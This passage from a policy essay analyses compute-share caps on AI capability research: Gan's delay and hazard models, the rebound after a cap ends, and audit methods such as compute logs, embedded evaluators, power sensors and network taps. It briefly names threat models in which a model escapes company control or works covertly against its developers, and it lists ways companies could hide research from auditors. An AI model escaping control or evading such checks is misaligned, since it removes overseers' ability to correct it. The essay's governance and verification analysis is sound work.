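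The same difference between the caps appears in a model built on other assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It assumes that this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, and leaves out the possibility of an explosion driven by software alone. A share cap cuts research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before, so in this model progress should return to its old rate. Under an absolute cap, research compute would stop growing, and so would the length of the tasks.

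Larsen and Dean's year is close to the 12.6-month limit, while Gan's equation gives only about nine months by the end of an 18-month takeoff. One reason for the gap may be that the AI Futures Project expects compute to matter more. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the group estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Gan's ε of 1/2 would make it only 3.2 times as fast. Raising ε to 0.7 matches the group's estimate and increases the nine months to 10.6. A cap that starts in January 2027 would also probably have some time to work before takeoff begins.

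### How quickly compute doubles

Gan's six-month doubling time comes from the compute that developers have used to train models since the early 2010s. Recent figures are a little slower. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a growth rate of 3.3 times a year for the world's stock of AI chips, which also means doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's compute grew about 2.2 times a year, doubling every 10.5 months. That figure seems to be in dollars, though, and a dollar buys more computing power each year.

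| Doubling time | Maximum delay from cutting 64% to 15% | Delay at the end of an 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.6 months | 9.1 months |
| 7 months | 14.7 months | 9.9 months |
| 10.5 months | 22 months | 11.8 months |

Slower growth raises the limit a lot, but a company takes longer to get near it. For an 18-month takeoff, all three doubling times give a delay of nine months to a year.

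Growth could speed up again. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so the leading companies' compute could also grow faster than the world total if they took a larger share. But Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to planning and building time, which would slow growth.

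The cap itself could speed up the growth of compute. Gan treats that growth as fixed, but points out that a company held to a research share could invest more to regain its speed. If the company doubled its compute every five months instead of six, the limit would fall from 12.6 months to 10.5.

### Most of the time comes early

The AI Futures Project itself objects that a constant share gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. In Gan's scenario, for example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, but capability passes the halfway mark only after 15.1 months, because research keeps accelerating.

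| Part of takeoff | At full speed | With a 15% share cap |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the capability gains | 15.1 months | 23.4 months |
| Second half | 2.9 months | 3.6 months |

More than eight of the nine months gained come in the first half. The second half, which accounts for three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario, lasts about three weeks longer. By then the capped company has so many extra chips that it does research at about 80% of the speed of an uncapped company at the same level of capability.

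Three extra weeks may be worth more at that stage than they sound. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how fast progress could become once AI does all AI research. If the returns to research stay at the levels estimated from past data and nothing else slows progress, the pace rises tenfold in about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Three weeks would contain about seven months of progress, but that speed would also make it very hard for a safety team to do much with the extra time.

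Starting the cap earlier makes the imbalance worse. The AI Futures Project says that earlier limits lengthen the time until AI automates coding but lengthen takeoff less than later limits would. Suppose a 15% cap begins in January 2027 and AI would otherwise have automated coding in January 2029. If we extend Gan's equation to cover those two years, the cap delays the automation of coding by ten months but lengthens the 18-month takeoff that follows by only about seven weeks.

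How bad this is depends on whether safety research done early still helps later. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that it may not. If researchers had slowed AI down for years before the transformer was invented, they would have had to throw out most of what they learned.

Westover worries more about braking too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake well before the edge, even if he knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may be weaker than he thinks.

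Gan's results also mostly favour having extra time early. If a company stops capability research for 12 months at the very start of takeoff and gives the freed compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and waiting adds little risk while the current model is fairly harmless. Late in takeoff, a dangerous model would already be running during the pause.

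Gan then tries assumptions that favor early research less. In this version, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start stops being useful. The best time for the pause moves to month 9, but waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%. So time gained early can be valuable if companies use it for safety research and AI has already automated coding. Time gained in 2027 would be less useful if the models that matter turn out to be very different from the ones available then.

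Tightening the cap as capabilities rise, or adding a waiting period, would make some of the time gained come later. If politicians won't accept both a cap and a waiting period, elifland and romeo would push for whichever is more feasible.

### Danger that grows with time

Slowing down can also do harm. Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is present in every month that a model of a given capability exists, because the model could, for example, escape the company's control. Step hazard comes with each advance, because a training run could, for example, produce a model with aims nobody expected. If a company takes twice as long to make the same advances, it faces state hazard for twice as many months and step hazard the same number of times.

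The monthly hazard in the model is:

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards. If S never grows, a constant limit on the research share always raises the total risk. In Gan's scenario, compute floors that delay the end of takeoff by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%. A lag on research models would raise it to about 92%, because it adds time late, when the models are most dangerous to have around.

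A cap therefore reduces this kind of risk only if people learn something useful while it is in force. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's example, in which a well-run slowdown cuts the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats the slowdown as a 12-month pause and finds that the numbers fit if each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. The benefit of extra time is thus an assumption of the scenario. Gan can test how different rules compare if the assumption is true, or if safety research is less productive.

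The table gives the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, from a starting level of 75%. Gan adjusted every rule except the last to use a year of delay.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors, with 25% for safety | −58.6 | −34.7 | −15.3 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | −54.8 | −35.0 | −20.8 |
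| Pause, with all compute going to customers | −12.3 | −8.2 | −6.4 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +20.8 | +24.5 |
| Lag on research models | −6.8 | +6.4 | +12.1 |
| More safety compute, taken from customers, with no delay | −29.1 | −14.9 | −7.4 |

The two pauses delay AI by the same amount, but one reduces the risk more than four times as much as the other. Moving compute from customers to safety, without any delay, also reduces risk more than a pause that sends everything to customers. These results are a serious problem for the November version of the share cap, which lets a company give all the freed chips to customers. The comparison is a little unfair to the cap, because the customers-only pause stops even the usual safety research, which a cap wouldn't do. Still, the August floors look much better on these figures than a ceiling alone.

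The risk ceiling does surprisingly badly. It limits the total hazard to about 5% a month, or 1.6% for each of three companies, and slows research just enough to stay below that. If safety research is as productive as assumed, this takes a year. If it is half as productive, the same ceiling takes 25 months, and at a quarter it takes 52. The companies then spend years just under the limit, and the small monthly risk adds up. With a fixed allocation, the dates stay the same however well safety research goes, but the risk varies. A government that can accept only one year of delay therefore knows in advance that a fixed allocation will fit.

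This doesn't settle the argument for risk ceilings, though. Gan's ceiling slows research and moves the freed compute to safety, while the AI Futures Project also wanted companies to be free to choose safer methods. The ceiling also beats the floors in two of the ten versions of safety research Gan tested, one where the research gets more productive as AI improves and one where it does so as compute grows.

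Gan also designs a policy that keeps both a ceiling and a one-year deadline. The company uses all its compute for safety research in the first year. Its compute quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which would probably bankrupt the company long before the deadline.

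All these numbers depend on judgements, and the 75% is at the high end. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10%. The even split between state and step hazard is also a judgement. A slower takeoff changes some results. If it lasts 36 months at full speed and safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise the risk by 1.7 percentage points instead of 5.4.

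### When the cap ends

A company under a share cap keeps all of its chips, so when the cap ends it can move them back to research and make up some of the delay. Going from 15% to 64% gives its researchers 4.3 times the compute and, at ε = 1/2, makes them about twice as fast. If a 15% cap covers the first 12 months of takeoff, the company is about five months behind when the cap ends but finishes takeoff only about three months late. A complete pause has the same weakness. By Gan's calculation, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end by only 5.2 months.

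The rebound is much larger after an absolute cap. After two years, a company whose compute doubles every six months would have 16 times as much compute, but its research compute would be unchanged. Lifting the cap would give its researchers 68 times the compute, and they would work about eight times as fast. An absolute cap would therefore gain the regulator more time than a share cap, but ending it would be much more dangerous.

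Forethought makes this criticism of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement with China. Under that plan, compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while governments held back software progress. If the agreement then collapsed, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have a stock of better methods that the agreement had stopped them from using.

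The AI Futures Project's answer is for each country to put its data centres where the other could destroy them in response to cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy the other's data centres, because it would lose its own in return, and perhaps most of its industry. Forethought would rather freeze the growth of compute first and let software improve slowly. A domestic version would limit how many chips companies could buy, which would remove most of the rebound. But it would also lose one of the main attractions of a share cap, which is that companies can earn more by serving more customers.

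The AI Futures Project worries less about a rebound at home because it expects domestic limits to last only about a year. Companies also might not catch up completely. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that impressive AI systems attract more researchers, so a period without them leaves fewer people working on the next ones. To catch up, a company would also have to take chips away from paying customers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, so those customers would have trouble finding replacements and would presumably offer to pay more.

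In Gan's model, a fast rebound can reduce the risk, because the company spends less time with each dangerous AI on the way up. A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises that chance. This assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed, and Gan warns that the result could reverse if faster advances are more dangerous. They probably are, since a company that builds a new generation every few weeks can't test each one properly.

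That is a good reason to lift a cap gradually, though progress would still be quick. If a regulator raised the limit from 15% back to 64% over a year while the company's total compute kept doubling every six months, its research compute would double about every three months.

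## Whether a cap is easier to check than a stop

All of these delays assume that the company keeps to its limit. Checking this is simple only if the company has switched its chips off. An inspector can then walk through the data centre or read its electricity meter, and any running job is a breach. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably have to work this way, with inspectors and satellites watching closed data centres, because the tools for checking what running chips do aren't ready. David claims no expertise, but this reason is plausible. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

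### What an inspector has to establish

Most people who want a stop would let companies keep selling their existing models. The chips would then stay on, and an inspector would have to tell permitted jobs from forbidden ones, just as under a cap.

| Rule | What an inspector must establish | What proves a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips off | No chip is running | Any use at all |
| Chips serve customers only | Every job serves a customer | One confirmed internal job |
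| Halt in capability gains, other internal work allowed | No internal job makes models more capable | One confirmed job of that kind |
| 15% share cap | The company's total compute, and how much of it goes to capability research | A share above 15% by more than the margin of error |

Checking a share cap requires two totals, the chips used for research and all the chips the company has, while checking an absolute cap requires only the first. An error in either total changes the share. If the auditor's count of all the company's chips is 10% too high, a 15% cap really allows research to use 16.5% of them.

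An example shows how much easier a stop is to check than a cap when the chips stay on. Suppose an inspector picks jobs at random, with bigger jobs more likely to be picked, and always sorts them correctly. If a company under a stop secretly puts 6% of its compute into capability research, checking 50 jobs gives the inspector about a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden job, which is enough to prove a violation. Now suppose a company under a 15% cap uses 21%, also six points over its limit. Finding research jobs doesn't prove a violation, because the cap allows most of them. To have the same chance of catching this company, with only a 5% risk of accusing one that kept to the cap, the inspector needs to check about 440 jobs.

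A cap also makes cheating easier to hide, because every company still has a team of researchers running experiments on new training methods. Under a halt, the existence of such a team is suspicious in itself.

Inspectors' mistakes cause more trouble under a stop than under a cap. If an inspector wrongly flags one innocent job in a hundred, a sample of fifty innocent jobs produces at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Someone has to investigate each alarm before calling it a breach. Under a cap, the same mistakes raise the measured share by only about one percentage point. A stop would also prohibit trivial uses, such as an engineer asking a chatbot to explain an error message, so a regulator would probably have to ignore small amounts of use, which would make the stop a very low cap.

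Sampling works only on jobs the auditor can see. Lifland divides the auditors' task into confirming that the compute they can see is allocated as claimed and confirming that there is no other compute. The second check is the same under a cap and a stop. It is easier because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). An auditor could compare a company's declared stock of chips with its suppliers' sales. Rented chips are harder to count because the company never owns them.

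### An audit in four steps

Larsen and Dean have the most detailed plan for checking a cap. They call it verified compute allocation disclosures. Even without a cap, a company could use it to prove that it had slowed down voluntarily.

The company logs every chip-hour in a database. Larsen and Dean sort jobs into four types: research, external inference, internal inference and monitoring. Every record includes the type of chip and the time. A research record also identifies the people and agents behind the job, while an inference record lists the account that sent the request, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is used in training. An internal agent's record also links to any research jobs the agent launched, and a monitoring record links to the jobs being monitored.

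The log also includes a transcript of each inference job, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the AI company promises not to keep what the customer sends. An auditor can count the tokens in a job covered by such an agreement but can't read it later to see what the work was for.

To classify its compute, the company converts its chip-hours to a common unit, decides which jobs count as capability research, and estimates how much of its compute is idle. The conversion can matter as much as the decision about which jobs count as research. For example, if a company uses 1,000 old chips for customers and 1,000 new ones for research, and each new chip does 2.5 times as much work, research takes 50% of the chips but 71% of the compute.

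Accountants would want a standard for this sorting, so that two auditors looking at the same records get the same answer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such a standard. It covers the compute used to develop a model, which is narrower than a company's whole allocation, but the difficulties are similar. The standard has to specify which activities count, leave little room for gaming, and avoid penalizing companies for work that manages risk.

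About every two weeks, the company publishes a report that gives its allocation and conversion ratios and explains how it made and checked the estimate. The report also includes the sample of project descriptions, possible mistakes, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate.

Larsen and Dean want these reports to appear where false statements are punished, such as in a company's financial disclosures. They admit that executives could still lie, and staff could still deceive their own leaders. People could also adjust their work to improve the published number without telling an outright lie, so Larsen and Dean suggest that companies explicitly deny engaging in the practices most prone to this. They also expect legal liability to lead to a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board will want to be sure the figures are right before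 they sign.

An outside auditor verifies the report. The other steps are of little use without this one. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in the public disclosures of 12 AI developers and found that an outsider could directly verify only 21% of them, or about 13, from what the developers had released. A claim about how a company allocated its compute would be harder to verify than most, because nobody outside the company can rerun two weeks of its computing.

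### What an error of 6% would cost

Larsen and Dean don't think these four steps could withstand the cheating that a real slowdown would encourage. A company could cheat by using compute that the log doesn't cover, labeling capability research as something else, or training on output it generated for customers.

They estimate that extra auditing would cut the error to about 6%. Their disclosures state everything as a share of total compute, so this probably means six percentage points of that total, in which case a reported 15% could really be as much as 21%. If it meant 6% of the reported share, the true share would be at most 15.9%, and the problem would nearly disappear.

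The delay formula, with compute doubling every six months, shows how much depends on this.

| True share for capability research | Maximum delay | Delay at the end of an 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (no error) | 12.6 months | 9.1 months |
| 15.9% (error of 6% of the reported share) | 12.1 months | 8.7 months |
| 21% (error of six points of total compute) | 9.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 6% (a halt with an error of six points) | 20.5 months | 15.6 months |

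Six points shorten the maximum delay by about three months, or by a little over two months in an 18-month takeoff. That is a substantial loss for a rule that gains about a year, but most of the benefit remains.

The last row matters more for the comparison with a stop. A halt in capability gains should delay the next model for as long as it lasts. But if a company can hide six percentage points of its compute, the halt is in effect a 6% share cap, and the hidden research grows with the company's stock of chips. The halt still gains about twice as much time as a 15% cap with the same amount hidden, but bad auditing also reduces the halt's benefit more.

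A regulator could allow for the error by setting the official limit at 9%, so that a cheater would reach only 15%. Honest companies would then lose six percentage points of compute for research that the rule was meant to leave them. If the regulator instead punished only companies that measure above 21%, every company could use six extra points. The problem gets worse as the cap gets tighter. At a limit of 5%, hiding six points more than doubles a company's research compute and shortens the maximum delay by almost seven months.

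All of this rests on an estimate that Larsen and Dean published quickly, and they say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal. No company has yet tested the method against staff paid to defeat it. Such a test would take few resources compared with what could be lost if the method first failed during a real slowdown.

### Embedded evaluators

The people best placed to check a compute log have started to work inside the companies. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the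 team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

Anthropic's reason for giving evaluators access also applies well to a compute audit. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, and gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Evaluators can see such information and publish their conclusions. METR already did something similar when it used internal figures on training compute to study how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

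Anthropic heavily redacted that assessment, which showed the limits of this arrangement. But METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That might be enough for a cap, because the public doesn't need to see the log if it can trust an evaluator who reports that the share was 14% and that nothing important was missing.

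OpenAI has been more restrictive. Altman promised evaluators employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on November 16:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will look at training, tests and internal use.
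- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and plans a second study of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

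None of these assignments includes checking how OpenAI divides its compute. The evaluators would also have difficulty noticing a discrepancy by chance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

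The terms reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is good news, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

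Like OpenAI, the research centre GovAI favours a narrow scope, at least at first. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment. It also calls for continuous assessments and detailed reports at least every quarter. These are sensible priorities for finding a dangerous model. A compute audit would be an additional job, done every fortnight by people who are good at reading accounts and tracing jobs through a cluster.

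Such people are in short supply. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators as struggling with the speed of AI development and the rising cost of compute. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of staff time to answer one main question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. A legal cap would remove that last problem, because a bad finding would have consequences whatever the company thought of it.

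### Whistleblowers and government auditors

Employees see things that logs don't record. The United Nations brief lists whistleblower protections as one way to verify what AI companies do, because these protections let staff credibly confirm or contradict what their employer says.

Whistleblowers would be more useful under a stop than under a cap. An engineer who sees colleagues training a new model during a halt knows that the company is in breach. Under a 15% cap, the same training would look like ordinary work, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the company's total had reached 14% or 21%. Only the few people who compile the figures would know. But any researcher can tell when the company has mislabelled their own project, and mislabelled work is one of the gaps that auditors find hardest to close. A regulator could ask project owners to confirm in writing how the company has classified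 their work. That would take little effort, and a large deception would then require many people to sign false statements.

Unlike an invited evaluator, a government auditor could demand records from chip suppliers, cloud companies and electricity companies, and fine a company that refused. Such audits have so far only been proposed, for example in Amodei's outline for a federal law. In August the AI Futures Project suggested letting one or more third parties test companies' internal models, to help the government enforce limits based on capability. Neither proposal would by itself give an auditor the compute log.

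Companies might prefer a government auditor to a competitor's word, but they would worry about leaks. Anyone who saw in a company's logs which experiments received the most chips could largely tell what the company thinks will work next. An auditor who saw the logs of three rivals would know more about the state of AI research than any one of those companies.

### Checks between rival states

An American regulator can inspect an American company and question its staff. China and the United States are unlikely to allow each other that much access, so researchers are looking for evidence that doesn't require either country to trust the other's records or show its models to the other's inspectors.

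One approach measures the electricity that chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted an AI chip's power supply with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that loops around a cable to measure its current. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idle time, training and inference, then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted work, inference and idle time. Anything that didn't resemble that work raised an alarm. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

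A great advantage of the method is that inspectors don't need examples of cheating to learn from, but they need a clean recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor's alarm stayed on for almost all of the declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the recording contained forbidden training, the monitor could miss later forbidden training without any sign that something was wrong.

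False alarms would also be a problem at scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a cluster of 100,000 set off false alarms that often, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips, which is reasonable because serious training uses many chips together.

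A coil may be able to distinguish training from inference, which is very promising for checking a ban on training. It is much less useful for checking a cap, because it can't distinguish a customer's coding agent from the company's own. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning would presumably look like inference too.

Another approach is to check samples of the work itself. A network tap copies the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. The inspector picks some of the recorded requests, runs the declared model on them using trusted chips, and compares the outputs. If 1% of the recorded outputs didn't come from the declared model, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The comparison has to allow for the small numerical differences that can arise when the same model runs on different chips.

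This shows that the declared work is real, but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors need another check for undeclared work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses several measures of both kinds that governments might add to existing data centres. One is to restrict communication between chips, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one. The essay originally left open whether such checks could be ready at short notice. A later note describes two of them, recomputing outputs and proving what a chip's memory contains, as probably workable, with prototypes expected within months.

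The technical work mostly suggests that a stop is easier to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification confirms that chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a global pause on training. Training verification confirms that training stays within agreed limits, and Lui calls it arguably more demanding. A cap that allows some training needs training verification. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, would start with inference only and add verified training later. Lui doesn't object to developing inference-only verification but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into it.

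*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a similar direction for the field. One of its examples of what a country might prove is that its compute is "only being used for inference and not training". Proving this would show compliance with a halt in training, but not whether AI agents were using the inference to design the next model, so much of a company's internal use would remain unchecked.

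A share cap has another weakness between rivals, because compliance with it depends on totals. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as the split between training and inference, won't be enough. The working-paper version describes its design as a first, high-level one that needs criticism on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

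The field is at least growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a meeting in May drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. They discussed sensors, recomputation and cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data.

| Check | State at the start of December 2026 | What it does for a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly for risk and alignment | Could audit the log if companies widened their assignments |
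| Companies' own compute figures | Anthropic has published a snapshot | Gives a starting point, but without an outside audit |
| Audited compute disclosures | Proposed | Measures the share directly |
| Government audits of compute | Proposed | Could compel companies and suppliers to hand over records |
| Sensors on power cables | Experiment | Detects training, but not the purpose of inference |
| Network taps and recomputation | Early prototypes and designs | Confirms declared inference, but not its purpose |

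Within one country, then, checking a cap requires auditors more than new technology, and governments could train and license auditors. Between rival countries, a shutdown looks feasible soonest, followed by a halt in training and then a cap.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it directly addresses companies' internal use of AI. It applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses and manages the risk of catastrophe from its internal use of its models. The company must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

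The law doesn't limit how much a company uses its AI internally or for what purpose, and it doesn't require the company to disclose what share of its compute goes to research. Its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who only schedules work on the chips might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

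The European Union's AI Act covers less of what happens inside a company. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the European market. The preamble says they shouldn't apply to a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A research model that a company never sells could therefore be largely exempt. Companies must document the training compute of models on the market and assess the most capable ones for systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice extends that assessment to a model's whole life, including its development. None of these measures shows how a company divides its chips between customers and research.

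Both laws rely heavily on what companies report about themselves, which the United Nations brief says can't replace outside oversight. Still, a company could give audited compute figures legal force without waiting for a new law. Larsen and Dean suggest starting by adding the figures to the company's SB 53 framework. The statute forbids materially misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Because that fine is very small for a company that spends billions on chips, Larsen and Dean want the figures moved to financial disclosures or binding regulation as soon as possible. Anthropic, whose shares now trade publicly, could include the figures in its next quarterly report.
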